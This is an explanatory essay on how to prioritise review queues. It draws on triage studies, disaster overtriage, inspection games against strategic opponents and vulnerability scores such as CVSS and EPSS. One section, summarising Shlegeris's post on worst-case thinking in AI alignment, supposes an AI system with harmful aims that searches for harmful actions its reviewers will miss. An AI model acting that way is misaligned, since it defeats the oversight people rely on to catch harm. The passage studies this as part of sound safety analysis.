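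Missed cases do more harm than false alarms. The classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 14% of cases, which then wait 1.03 hours. But it misses one severe case in ten, and those wait 10.3 hours. The average wait for severe cases is 0.9 × 1.03 + 0.1 × 10.3 = 1.96 hours, the same as if the classifier flagged 60% of all cases and missed none. If harm rises faster than waiting time, flagging 60% is better for the severe cases because none of them waits 10 hours, though the harmless cases wait longer.

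The delay that extra flags cause for severe cases depends on how busy the reviewer is. If 0.5 cases arrive an hour, severe cases wait 0.51 hours with perfect flags and 0.71 hours with 60% of cases flagged, a difference of twelve minutes. If 1.5 cases arrive an hour, more than the reviewer can finish, unflagged cases pile up without limit. Severe cases still wait only 1.08 hours with perfect flags, but they wait 10 hours with 60% of cases flagged. Once more than two thirds of cases are flagged, flagged cases alone arrive faster than the reviewer can check them, so the wait for severe cases also grows without limit.

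### Emergency departments

Hospitals have run queues like this for decades. A triage nurse rates each arriving patient's urgency. The nurse may rate a patient as more urgent than they are (*overtriage*) or less urgent than they are (*undertriage*).

The largest study of how often this happens is *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023). Most American emergency departments use the index, which runs from level I for the most critically ill to level V. Five doctors and three nurses developed rules for judging from the medical record whether each rating was right, and the team applied them to 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian hospitals between 2016 and 2020. A patient rated level III counted as undertriaged if they later needed a critical intervention, such as a breathing tube. A patient rated II or III counted as overtriaged if they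 used fewer than two kinds of resource, such as blood tests or scans.

Nurses erred mostly on the side of caution, overtriaging 28.9% of patients and undertriaging 3.3%. Even so, only 66% of the patients who needed a critical intervention had a rating of I or II. Some patients with strokes that needed clot-dissolving drugs had a rating of IV.

The undertriage rate and the sensitivity can both be low because critical illness is rare. The study's figures imply that only about 3% of patients needed a critical intervention, so missing a third of them adds just one percentage point to the undertriage rate. Most of the overtriage has little to do with danger, because it consists largely of patients who needed one test when the nurse expected two or more. Sax and colleagues counted overtriage as "meaningful" only when patients rated II or III needed no resources, which was the case in 374,000 visits,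 or 7% of the total.

The two-class queue gives a rough idea of how much the misses delay severe cases. The nurses put about 18% of patients in the top two levels. If a classifier flagged 18% of cases and caught 66% of the severe ones, severe cases would wait 4.4 hours on average, not much less than if it flagged 90% of cases and caught every severe one. Real departments have more staff and more levels, so these waiting times don't apply to them, but the comparison suggests that a high overtriage rate is not evidence that severe cases are safe.

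With a fixed amount of information, hospitals have to choose between reducing undertriage and reducing overtriage, but better information at triage could probably reduce both. Sax and colleagues found more of both errors in some groups, including men, younger patients and people from poor neighbourhoods. Compared with white patients, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage and a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage. If nurses had simply been more cautious with one group than another, that group would have had more overtriage and less undertriage. Rates also differed between hospitals, by a factor of three for undertriage and 2.5 for overtriage.

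The study judged ratings by treatment that the nurse could not have known about. Some patients get worse after triage, so a rating that was reasonable at the time could be counted as wrong. The study also did not measure what happened to patients as a result of their ratings, so its results can't be used to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one patient. It did not cover the newer version of the index.

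Telephone triage is also less safe for dangerous cases than for common ones. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of out-of-hours services in which triage was safe for 97% of all callers, but for only 89% of urgent callers and 46% in high-risk groups.

### Targets and denominators

Trauma surgeons openly accept more overtriage than undertriage. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the American College of Surgeons has suggested that 5% undertriage and 25% to 35% overtriage are acceptable for injured patients. These figures are better treated as a rule of thumb than as a current requirement. The College revised the current edition of its *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) in July 2025, and its new standards take effect in October 2027.

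A 35% target for overtriage is ambiguous unless it specifies the denominator. Sax and colleagues divide the number of overtriaged patients by all visits. Frykberg (2002), in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, divides it by the number of patients whom staff sent to immediate care. A third option is to divide it by the number of patients who were not critical.

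Suppose 5 of 100 patients are critical and a hospital flags 60, including all five. The 55 false alarms are 55% of all patients (the first method), 92% of flagged patients (the second) and 58% of non-critical patients (the third). Under a 35% ceiling, the hospital could flag 40 patients if the rate were a share of all patients, but only 7 if it were a share of those flagged. If "immediate care" meant the top two levels, the overtriage rate in the Californian hospitals would be nearly 90% by Frykberg's method, instead of 28.9%. Level II includes many patients who are at high risk but don't yet need a critical intervention, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the nurses triaged badly.

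Accepting 35% of one error and 5% of the other also doesn't mean that a missed patient counts as much as seven false alarms, because the two rates can apply to groups of different sizes. If the 5% refers to critical patients and the 35% to the rest, then 100 patients, 5 of them critical, would produce on average about 33 false alarms and 0.25 missed patients, or 133 false alarms for each miss.

### Overtriage after bombings

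Under ordinary conditions, doctors have seen overtriage mainly as a waste of money and staff time. Frykberg, a trauma surgeon, reports that an overtriage rate of about 50% was generally considered necessary to eliminate undertriage. He argues that overtriage could kill patients in a disaster, because a crowd of lightly injured people at the hospital door makes it harder to find the few who are dying.

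He used data from ten bombings, or groups of bombings, between 1969 and 1995. They left 1,880 survivors, 294 of them critically injured. After the Guildford pub bombings of 1974, the overtriage rate (the share of patients sent to immediate care who were not critical) was 8%, and none of the 22 critical patients died. After the Beirut barracks bombing of 1983, the rate was 80%, and 7 of the 19 critical patients died. Across all ten, the correlation between the overtriage rate and the death rate of critical patients was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

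That is a very strong correlation, but it rests on 37 deaths. At Cu Chi in Vietnam, one of three critical patients died, so one fewer death would have made the rate zero instead of 33%. Frykberg also points out that in isolated places such as Beirut and Cu Chi, doctors had to evacuate everyone over long distances, which would raise both overtriage and deaths without one causing the other. However, leaving out those two bombings only lowers the correlation to about 0.90.

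A more serious problem is that both rates depend on how many patients are counted as critical. Imagine that 40 survivors go to immediate care and 5 of them die. If the hospital counts 10 of the 40 as critical, its overtriage rate is 75% and its critical death rate is 50%. If it uses a looser definition and counts 30 as critical, the rates are 25% and 17%, for the same patients and the same care. Differences in how hospitals defined "critical" would therefore be enough to produce a correlation between the rates. In the two series with the lowest overtriage, Guildford and Craigavon in Northern Ireland, about a third of survivors counted as critical, compared with 27% or less in the others.

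We also can't tell from the data how much harm stricter triage would have done, because Frykberg found no reported case of undertriage in any of the bombings. He does mention a computer simulation by Hirshberg and coworkers in which cutting overtriage from 50% to 25% did not improve outcomes.

*Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong, 2007) used a fuller simulation. Casualties went through triage one at a time, those labelled critical competed for trauma bays with operating rooms attached, and critical patients became more likely to die the longer they waited. Higher overtriage sometimes went with more deaths and sometimes with fewer, depending on its cause. In every scenario, the ratio of critical patients to available treatment units affected deaths more than overtriage did.

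The same overtriage rate can occur with fewer or more patients competing for treatment, as an invented example shows. Of 100 casualties, 20 are critical, and triage correctly labels 90% of the critical patients and 75% of the others. Staff then treat 18 critical patients and 20 false alarms as urgent, an overtriage rate of 20 ÷ 38 = 53%. If only 10 casualties were critical and the other 80 were unchanged, the rate would rise to 20 ÷ 29 = 69%, although only 29 patients would be competing for treatment instead of 38. If there were still 20 critical casualties but 160 others, the rate would also be 69%, with 58 patients competing.

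Frykberg was among the doctors who replied in Armstrong, Hammond and colleagues (2008), which repeated the title of Hupert's paper and added "The Evidence Says 'Yes'". They objected that casualties in a real disaster almost never arrive in an orderly sequence, that few critical patients need an operating room, and that the model's triage method is meant for the disaster scene and is of little use at a hospital door. The model also had a single triage decision, whereas real hospitals sort patients repeatedly and correct earlier mistakes.

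The last objection from Armstrong and colleagues may help Hupert's side as much as their own, since it means that a false alarm takes up resources only until the next check. Armstrong's group acknowledged that hospitals had coped better with overtriage in four attacks between 2001 and 2007 than in earlier ones, but could not identify why. They maintained that every setting has a point at which the system is overwhelmed, and noted that deaths in the model had risen when extra lightly injured patients arrived. Hupert's group agreed but said that the effect is not linear and depends on the number of critical casualties per treatment bay.

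By then the two sides nearly agreed, and the two-class queue behaves much as both describe. False alarms barely matter when the reviewer has time to spare, but they become disastrous once flagged cases alone exceed capacity. Frykberg's straight-line relationship probably doesn't hold in general, but his warning applies to any service that keeps its everyday tolerance for false alarms during a surge. A hospital expecting hundreds of casualties can add treatment bays, sort more strictly or sort repeatedly. Hupert's results suggest that adding bays helps most, if it is possible.

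### Software that sorts patients

Symptom checkers, which ask people about their symptoms and advise them where to go, at first erred on the side of caution. In one study cited by Nguyen and colleagues, whose lead author worked for a company that makes such a program, they told 85% of users to see a doctor. In 2015 they made 2.8 overtriage errors for every undertriage error. By 2020 the ratio had fallen to 1.1, but they still missed 40% of emergencies. These programs are now old, and most of the tests used written descriptions of imaginary patients, but ChatGPT Health also missed about half of the emergencies in a more recent test.

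In radiology, AI more often decides the order in which a specialist looks at scans. Cai and Zychlinski model a department in which software sorts scans into suspected-positive and suspected-negative queues and radiologists check both. Many hospitals already use products that put suspected positives at the top of the list. This gets help to most sick patients sooner, but those the software misses wait in the slower queue behind many healthy people.

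Cai and Zychlinski's rule is a version of c × μ ÷ θ that accounts for the software's sensitivity and specificity, how common the disease is, and the benefit of correcting each kind of error. It also accounts for *anchoring*, the tendency of a first opinion to influence the second. They assume that radiologists take longer to overturn a wrong AI diagnosis than to confirm a right one.

This can change the order. If a radiologist needs 10 minutes for a severe case and 5 for a harmless one, the 140 flagged cases from the earlier classifier, 45 of them severe, take an average of 6.6 minutes each. If anchoring doubles the time needed to dismiss a false alarm, the average rises to 10 minutes and the flagged queue's score falls by a third. With more false alarms or stronger anchoring, it could be better to review the suspected-negative queue first.

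In Cai and Zychlinski's simulations, their rule does better than a common benchmark, especially when the software is only moderately accurate. These results come from a model, not from patients, and depend on how strong anchoring really is. Sorting also takes time. In earlier models that they review, triage was worthwhile when it was quick and many patients were waiting, which is an argument for software that can read a scan within moments. But Cai and Zychlinski find that a department may do better without AI triage in extreme cases, where the software is often wrong and its mistakes take a long time to correct.

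## When an opponent chooses where to strike

Fraudsters, smugglers and hackers may change their plans once they learn what reviewers check, whereas a patient's illness does not change when a hospital sorts its queue differently. A *strategic adversary* is an opponent who sees or guesses the review rule and chooses what to attempt based on it.

Better records can't fully solve this problem for expected severity. The records show what people attempted under the old review rule, and a new rule may change what they attempt. Type D ranked last among the forty cases because only one D case in ten thousand goes wrong by chance. But an opponent who could make any case go wrong would choose D if reviewers left the D cases unchecked, and the one-in-ten-thousand figure would be irrelevant.

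### Rankings that change the threat

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a government whose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because the government may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they may be too hard to carry out. He therefore chooses the third, so the two attacks judged most likely do not happen, whatever order the experts choose.

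A second attacker has little idea what will work, so he chooses the attack the experts consider most likely to succeed. Any ranking then comes true, even a random one. The experts could give the same estimates in both examples, and the accuracy of those estimates would depend entirely on how the attacker used them.

Brown and Cox criticised a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security promoted, in which risk is the probability of an attack times the probability that it succeeds times its consequences. This is expected severity with the probability split into two factors. The formula's defenders had argued that probabilities for terrorism are no different in kind from probabilities for natural hazards or machine failures.

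### One check for three channels

Suppose an opponent can harm an organisation through three channels. A successful attempt causes 100 units of harm through the first, 40 through the second and 10 through the third. Reviewers can check only one channel at a time, but a check always stops an attempt through that channel. The opponent makes one attempt, knowing how often reviewers check each channel but not which one they will check this time.

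This is a simple *inspection game*, a model in which an inspector with limited resources tries to stop someone who has an incentive to break the rules. Researchers have applied such games to arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion (von Stengel, 2014, *Recursive Inspection Games*).

If reviewers always check the channel with the worst possible harm, the opponent uses the second channel and the organisation loses 40. Reviewers could instead check each channel in proportion to its harm, so that they check the first 66.7% of the time, the second 26.7% and the third 6.7%. The expected loss from an attempt is then 33.3 through the first channel, 29.3 through the second and 9.3 through the third, so the opponent chooses the first.

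Reviewers can do better by making the two most harmful channels equally attractive. If they check the first with probability x and the second the rest of the time, the expected losses are equal when

100 × (1 − x) = 40 × x,

so x is 100 ÷ 140, or 71.4%. They check the second channel 28.6% of the time and never check the third. An attempt through either of the first two now costs 28.6 on average, and an attempt through the third costs only 10. Moving checks from one of the first two channels to any other would raise the expected loss through the channel that lost them, and the opponent would switch to it.

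A randomised schedule is therefore the best protection against the worst case. Ranking by worst harm leads to a loss of 40, which is 40% more than with the randomised schedule. The reviewers also have to draw the channel at random each time. If they checked the first channel from Monday to Friday and the second at weekends, the proportions would be the same, but an opponent who noticed the pattern would use the first channel on a Saturday and cause a loss of 100.

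Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, find the same contrast when a defender divides a limited resource among several sites and each unit allocated to a site has a constant effect. If chance determines which site is hit, the defender should concentrate the resource on the sites where it has the most impact. If an adversary chooses the site, the defender should spread the resource to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of allocating resources proportionally.

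Updating the probabilities does not help if the opponent adjusts faster than the reviewers. Suppose reviewers always check the channel that the opponent used last year. In a year when they check the second channel, the opponent uses the first and takes 100. The next year they check the first, so the opponent returns to the second and takes 40. The loss averages 70 per attempt, about two and a half times the average under the randomised schedule.

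The records can also mislead reviewers who are already doing well. If the opponent has to choose without knowing the reviewers' odds, its safest plan is to use the first channel 28.6% of the time and the second 71.4%. Both channels then have an expected severity of 28.6, so judging by the records, it doesn't matter which one reviewers check. If they then checked only one, the opponent could switch to the other.

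### Schedules, penalties and insiders

Sometimes the opponent can watch inspections as they happen. Von Stengel's paper extends a classic game by Dresher, in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover and the violator counts the inspections. Suppose there are three periods and one inspection, and the violator wants to break the rules once and would lose as much by being caught as they would gain by succeeding. A violator who knew which period would be inspected would always succeed.

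Under von Stengel's formula, the inspector should visit in the first period with probability one quarter. If no visit occurs then, the inspector should visit in the second period with probability one third, and otherwise in the third. This cuts the violator's expected gain to half the value of a successful violation. Choosing each period with probability one third would leave the violator with two thirds of that value, because an early visit would be more likely and the violator can act freely after it. The inspector benefits from holding the inspection back because it deters violations while it remains unused.

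Inspectors rarely know whether anyone broke the rules while they weren't looking, but in von Stengel's model the best inspection schedule is the same whether they know or not.

Publishing the odds can even help. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), uses the term "leadership" for an inspector announcing a strategy and committing to it. When a caught violation leaves both sides worse off, a credible commitment to the randomised schedule leads the other side to obey the rules for as long as inspections remain. The inspector should announce only the odds and keep the date of the visit secret.

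Penalties can change the answer to the three-channel game as well. Suppose the opponent gains whatever the organisation loses, but pays a penalty F when caught. An attempt through a channel with harm L breaks even for the opponent if reviewers check that channel with probability

L ÷ (L + F).

With a penalty of 80, attempts on the three channels break even when the chances of a check are 55.6%, 33.3% and 11.1%, which add up to one unit of checking. With a larger penalty, the reviewers can make every attempt lose on average, so an opponent who can choose to do nothing will do so. The third channel now needs some checks too, because otherwise it would still offer a gain of 10 with no risk. Such a penalty may deter employees, who can lose their jobs, but probably not anonymous criminals abroad.

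In *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), Yan, Li and colleagues study insiders who might snoop in hospital records. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff opened patient records about 1.8 million times on a workday, which set off more than 30,000 alerts of various types. Most of these alerts had innocent explanations, and privacy officials could check only a small part of them. Yan and colleagues consider ranking alert types by the potential impact of a violation inadequate, because someone who wants to snoop can weigh the benefit of each kind of violation against the chance of an audit.

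In this model, the chance of catching a violation is roughly the share of alerts of that type that the auditors check. Suppose 60 alerts of type X and 40 of type Y arrive in a day and auditors can check 50. If they always finish X before starting Y, they check 83% of X and none of Y, so violators can avoid being caught by choosing Y. If they toss a coin each day to decide which type to check first, an alert of either type has a 50% chance of being checked. Checking at most 30 alerts of type X and using the other 20 checks on type Y gives the same result.

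Yan and colleagues combine these two methods by drawing the order of alert types at random and capping the time spent on each. Finding the best policy is computationally hard even when the order is fixed, so they used approximate methods. On the hospital's logs and a set of 1,000 credit card applications, the resulting policies did significantly better than policies that ignored the opponent's response. But the tests used modeled violators who knew the auditors' policy completely, which few real employees would.

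*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) criticises this model for fixing the order before anyone knows how many alerts will arrive, and for covering only one period. After an unusually quiet morning, auditors could reasonably change their plans for the afternoon.

### The cost of misjudging the opponent

The randomised schedule protects against an opponent, but it is wasteful if there isn't one. Suppose attempts in the three-channel example arrive at random, with 5% through the first channel, 60% through the second and 35% through the third. The channels' expected severities are 5, 24 and 3.5. Reviewers who know this should always check the second channel, which leaves an expected loss of 5 + 3.5 = 8.5.

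| Policy | Checks on each channel | Loss against an adversary | Expected loss if attempts are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always check the worst possible harm | 100%, 0, 0 | 40 | 27.5 |
| In proportion to possible harm | 66.7%, 26.7%, 6.7% | 33.3 | 22.5 |
| Equalising mix | 71.4%, 28.6%, 0 | 28.6 | 22.1 |
| In proportion to expected severity | 15.4%, 73.8%, 10.8% | 84.6 | 13.6 |
| Always check the highest expected severity | 0, 100%, 0 | 100 | 8.5 |

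Planning for chance errors when an opponent chooses where to strike raises the loss by 71.4, from 28.6 to 100, while the opposite mistake raises it by 13.6, from 8.5 to 22.1. Always checking the worst channel is a poor choice in both cases, because the equalising mix has a lower loss.

Reviewers who are unsure whether they face an adversary can weight the loss from each mistake by its probability. The equalising mix has the lower expected loss when the chance of facing an adversary is above 13.6 ÷ (13.6 + 71.4), or about 16%. Below that, always checking the second channel does better.

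Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, make a similar comparison for 47 American urban areas sharing $675 million of defence spending. In their model, a strategic attacker sees the spending and strikes wherever the expected loss is still greatest, while a non-strategic attacker chooses cities with fixed probabilities. Shan and Zhuang ask whether the government loses more by wrongly assuming that every attacker is strategic or by wrongly assuming that none is.

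In the study's twelve main cases, assuming a strategic attacker worked at least as well as assuming a non-strategic one whenever the probability of a non-strategic attacker was 73% or less. In some cases, it worked at least as well at any probability. The cutoff stayed above 58% across the budgets tested, but according to the study it can fall below 50% in extreme cases.

This result may be partly due to how the non-strategic attackers behave. In the main cases, they strike only New York or choose with equal probability among the top two, the top five or all 47 cities by value. A defender who wrongly expects a strategic attacker still protects the most valuable cities, so the mistake does limited damage. When the non-strategic attacker could strike any of the 47, expecting a strategic attacker led to exactly the same losses as expecting a non-strategic one.

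Assuming an adversary can be the worse mistake when the possible harms are similar and random attempts are easy to predict. Suppose the three channels could cause harms of 100, 90 and 80, and every random attempt uses the third. Checking only the third prevents all random harm but lets an adversary cause a harm of 100, while the equalising mix allows an expected harm of 59.5 in either case. The mix is better only if the chance of an adversary is above about 60%. Assuming an adversary is often the safer mistake, but reviewers should check that this holds for their own queue.

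Resources can be spread across several targets in very unequal shares. New York accounted for about half of the expected property losses in Shan and Zhuang's data but received only $47 million of the $675 million in actual grants in 2004. Fresno, with expected losses of $0.2 million, received $7 million. In one of their examples, with a 50% chance that the attacker is strategic, the best allocation gives New York about $323 million, divides the rest among the next four urban areas and gives the other 42 nothing.

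### What the attacker knows

A defender can make the wrong choice even if the attacker never learns about the risk ranking. In another example from Brown and Cox, an attacker chooses between plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can cut the death toll to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both.

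An ordinary risk assessment predicts plan B and recommends defending only against it. This recommendation is right if the attacker can learn nothing more, because defending only against plan B saves an expected 540,000 lives, compared with 480,000 for defending against both plans.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B would work. If it would, which has a 60% chance, he uses it. Otherwise he tries plan A, which has a 30% chance of success. Defending only against B still saves 540,000 lives, but defending against both now saves (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 800,000 = 576,000. Defending against both is now the best choice, even though the defender's own estimates have not changed.

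The difference is larger if the attacker can research both plans and prefers A when both would work. He then has a 30% chance of carrying out A and a 42% chance of carrying out B. Defending against both plans again saves 576,000 lives, but defending only against B saves 378,000.

Brown and Cox in effect recommend Wald's minimax rule, applied only to the sets of probabilities that the attacker might act on. Across these three situations, defending only against B could result in as many as 342,000 expected deaths, while defending against both would result in at most 144,000.

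Records of past attacks can also point the wrong way, as Brown and Cox show with invented figures for two other types of attack.

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B attacks succeed about twice as often as type A attacks for both elite and ordinary attackers. B looks weak in the bottom row only because ordinary attackers carried out nearly all of the B attacks. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen defences against A. If this pushes elite attackers towards B, the share of attacks that succeed will rise.

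In a review queue, a low rate of harm in one channel may mean that the channel is safe, or only that skilled opponents have had no reason to use it yet. If reviewers move their checks elsewhere because of that low rate, opponents may then have a reason to use the channel.

### Accidents and attacks in the same queue

Many queues contain both honest mistakes and deliberate attempts to deceive. A tax office, for example, deals with people who misread a form and people who lie on it. In *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, Zhuang and Bier (2007) study a defender who must divide spending between defending against an attacker, who can respond to that spending, and protecting against natural disasters, which can't.

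Extra defence can make an attacker either give up or try harder. In one of their examples, the chance that an attack does damage is

a ÷ (10 × (a + d + 1)),

where a is the attacker's effort and d is the defender's spending. Suppose each unit of effort costs the attacker 1 and successful damage is worth 500. With no defence, the attacker's best effort is about 6.1, and the chance of damage is 8.6%. If the defender spends 11.5, the best effort rises to 12.5 and the chance of damage falls to 5.0%. Had the attacker's effort stayed the same, the chance would have fallen to 3.3%, so a defender who ignored the response would overestimate the benefit. Beyond this point more defence reduces the attacker's effort, and at 49 the attacker gives up.

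Attackers can also move to a less protected target. In another of Zhuang and Bier's examples, a target is worth protecting against terrorism when it is the only one. Once the attacker has a second, more attractive target, the defender does better to protect the first against natural disasters and the second against terrorism. The defender gains less from strengthening individual targets against attack as the number of targets grows.

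Zhuang and Bier therefore suggest that the Department of Homeland Security's strong emphasis on terrorism over natural disasters may have been misplaced. They exempt from this criticism measures such as intelligence and border security, which don't depend on guessing the target. In a review queue, the same reasoning favours some checks for honest mistakes, since catching one taxpayer's misread form doesn't cause another taxpayer to misread one. It also favours measures that cover every channel, such as verifying who is submitting a case.

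Zhuang and Bier intend their model only for qualitative insight, because its inputs are hard to estimate. One general result is that a defender does at least as well by publicising defences as by keeping them secret, provided the attacker has a single best response. As with inspections, this supports publicising the level of protection, but not revealing which case reviewers will check next.

### Reasons to assume the worst about AI

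Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, often assume that whatever can go wrong will. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) argues that they have several different reasons for doing so and often confuse them.

Shlegeris mainly distinguishes between facing an opponent and drawing from a set that contains some bad members. If an AI system has harmful aims and people check its proposed actions, it may search for a harmful action that they will miss. Showing that such actions are rare is then little comfort, because the system is looking for them. The training process that produces AI systems, by contrast, is not trying to harm anyone, so the chance that it produces a system with harmful aims depends on how common such systems are among those it could produce. He says he had been mixing up these two situations until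 shortly before he wrote the post.

Suppose an AI system's output could cause damage in 1,000 equally harmful ways, and reviewers have blocked 990 of them. If harmful outputs arise at random, with each way equally likely, the reviewers have prevented 99% of the harm. If the system aims to cause damage and can identify every way, they have prevented none, because it will use one of the remaining ten. A system that can identify only a random 100 of the ways has about a 65% chance of identifying at least one that still works. How far reviewers should assume the worst therefore depends on the system's abilities as well as its aims.

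Shlegeris also lists reasons to assume the worst that don't involve an opponent. Most of the possible outcomes may be bad, so that a bad one is likely even by chance. Cryptographers assume that someone is intercepting every message because a method that works under that assumption also works under easier conditions. A project may need many things to go right, so it makes sense to remove a hundred unlikely causes of failure one by one. People also tend to be too optimistic about their plans.

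Another reason is that, if the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as safety work increases, a little more work helps most when the odds are about even. On that curve, it helps about 25 times as much at a 50% chance of disaster as at a 1% chance. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely may therefore choose to work on scenarios that are worse than they expect, while someone who thinks it very likely should work on scenarios that are better than they expect.

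The post received mixed reviews on the forum where it appeared. One reviewer called it "relatively banal" and complained that it read like a list with no clear connection between the items. The same reviewer thought it explained the idea behind the S-shaped curve poorly and said little about how the arguments differ at a deeper level. Another said it revealed a confusion they hadn't known they had and gave them a good framework for thinking about it. The complaint about structure is fair, because the general point about optimism has little to do with the rest. The distinction between an opponent and chance is more useful, because the two call for different evidence.

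Mary Phuong proposed reducing the list to two questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to concentrate on the situations where they do. The three-channel game is about the first question, because an adversary makes harm through an unchecked channel more likely. A reviewer who puts a type D case first without suspecting an adversary can justify that choice only under the second question. That reviewer can accept that the chance of harm is one in ten thousand, but still has to explain why an hour spent on D would prevent more harm than an hour spent on B.

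## Software vulnerabilities: severity scores and exploitation forecasts

Hundreds of thousands of software flaws, or *vulnerabilities*, are publicly known. Using one to attack a system is called *exploiting* it. For each new vulnerability, a security team has to find out whether its systems are affected, then test and install a fix. Few teams keep up with this work. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which the median company fixed 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities in a month, and a quarter of companies fixed less than 6.6%.

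FIRST, a non-profit organisation for security response teams, publishes two free scores that can help a team decide which software flaws to address first. One rates how severe a flaw is if things go badly, and the other forecasts whether attackers will try to use it. These correspond roughly to ranking by worst-case severity and by expected severity.

### Severity in a reasonable worst case

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Most published ratings are *base scores*, which, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), reflect the "reasonable worst-case impact" across the environments where the software runs. Assessors count only outcomes they are confident an attacker could achieve, but they assume that the attacker knows everything about the flaw and that the system has any unusual configuration the attack requires.

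The base score combines impact and exploitability ratings. Impact ratings cover how far an attack would expose data, corrupt it or make it unavailable, both on the flawed system and on others that depend on it. Exploitability ratings cover how easy the attack is, for example whether it works over the internet or requires physical access, and whether the attacker needs an account. The base score is therefore not a pure measure of worst-case severity, since a flaw that lets an attacker erase a disk scores lower if the attack requires physical access.

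Organisations can adjust the score for their own defences and for signs that attackers are using the flaw. If they don't, version 4.0 of the system uses the most severe values for these factors, as though attackers were already using the flaw.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has treated missing facts in the same way. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, as of July 2024, explains that analysts assumed the worst about any detail a vendor withheld and gave a flaw with no published details a 10.0. A 10.0 could therefore mean either that analysts had confirmed the worst or that they knew nothing about the flaw. Publishing more details could lower a flaw's score but never raise it, so the least documented flaws tended to move up the queue.

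### A forecast for the next 30 days

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe an attempt to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It is a machine-learning model trained on attacks detected by security companies' sensors, and it produces new scores every day. The version that Jacobs and colleagues describe used 1,477 variables for each flaw, including the vendor, phrases in the description and whether anyone had published working attack code.

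Exploitation forecasts, unlike CVSS scores, are probabilities, so a team can combine them to estimate the chance that someone will try to exploit at least one of the vulnerabilities in its systems.

An EPSS score covers attempts to exploit a flaw anywhere in the world, whether or not they succeed. According to FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it does not account for an organisation's own defences or for how much damage an attack would do. The score also depends on what the sensors can detect, and Wixey, in *Prioritizing patching*, notes a bias towards attacks made over a network against devices at its edge. CERT/CC, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, called it oversimplified and misleading to describe EPSS as the probability that a flaw "will be exploited in the wild".

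FIRST advises teams to ignore the forecast once they have evidence of real exploitation. The best-known public record of such evidence is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA started in 2021. CISA adds a flaw when the flaw has an official identifier, there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it or tried to, and defenders have a clear remedy. Federal civilian agencies must then fix it by a set date.

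The catalogue is useful but far from complete. Wixey counted 1,238 entries in December 2024. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) describes a private list of 4,599 entries maintained by the company VulnCheck. The EPSS developers count any attempt their sensors detect, and they record activity against about 12,000 flaws every month.

### Why multiplying the scores doesn't work

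Expected severity is probability times harm. Wixey reports that EPSS's creators advise against estimating it by multiplying a flaw's EPSS probability by its CVSS score, because CVSS scores, like labels such as "low" and "high", only put flaws in order.

To build CVSS version 4.0, FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups of similar severity and used experts' comparisons to rank the groups. It then fitted that ranking onto the scale from 0 to 10, keeping the existing boundaries for labels such as "high" and "critical". A score of 10 therefore doesn't mean twice the harm of a 5. Earlier versions used an equation, but FIRST describes their scores as an approximate rank order too.

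Wixey compares a flaw that has a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS probability of 0.8% with one that scores 6.3 and has a probability of 89.9%. Multiplying score by probability gives 0.08 for the first flaw and 5.7 for the second, which ranks the second higher. But the first would have the higher expected severity if exploiting it did more than 112 times as much harm, which is conceivable if it gives control of a hospital's network and the second exposes a few email addresses. The CVSS scores aren't enough to rule out a difference that large.

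Multiplying also gives severity very little influence on the product. Among flaws that CVSS rates "medium" or higher, the largest score is only 2.5 times the smallest, while EPSS probabilities can differ by a factor of a thousand. The product also counts ease of attack twice, since CVSS base scores include it and the EPSS model uses CVSS ratings as inputs.

To calculate expected severity properly, an organisation would have to estimate its own loss from an attack. FIRST excludes financial losses, the number of customers affected and damage to reputation from CVSS.

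### 31,779 flaws from 2024

In *Evaluating Vulnerability Prioritization Strategies Based on CVSS and EPSS*, a paper for a 2026 Brazilian security conference, Pinto tested simple rules on 31,779 flaws published in 2024. By April 2026, CISA had listed 156 of them as exploited. Each rule selects every flaw that meets a threshold, and the last four rules in the table use both scores.

| Rule | Flaws selected | Exploited flaws among them (of 156) | Flaws selected per exploited flaw |
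|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 5 or more | 27,715 | 155 | 179 |
| CVSS 7 or more | 13,532 | 130 | 104 |
| CVSS 9 or more | 2,714 | 64 | 42 |
| CVSS 10 | 132 | 7 | 19 |
| EPSS above 0.05% | 3,740 | 62 | 60 |
| EPSS above 0.1% | 309 | 41 | 7.5 |
| EPSS above 0.5% | 44 | 28 | 1.6 |
| EPSS above 1% | 26 | 21 | 1.2 |
| EPSS above 5% | 5 | 4 | 1.3 |
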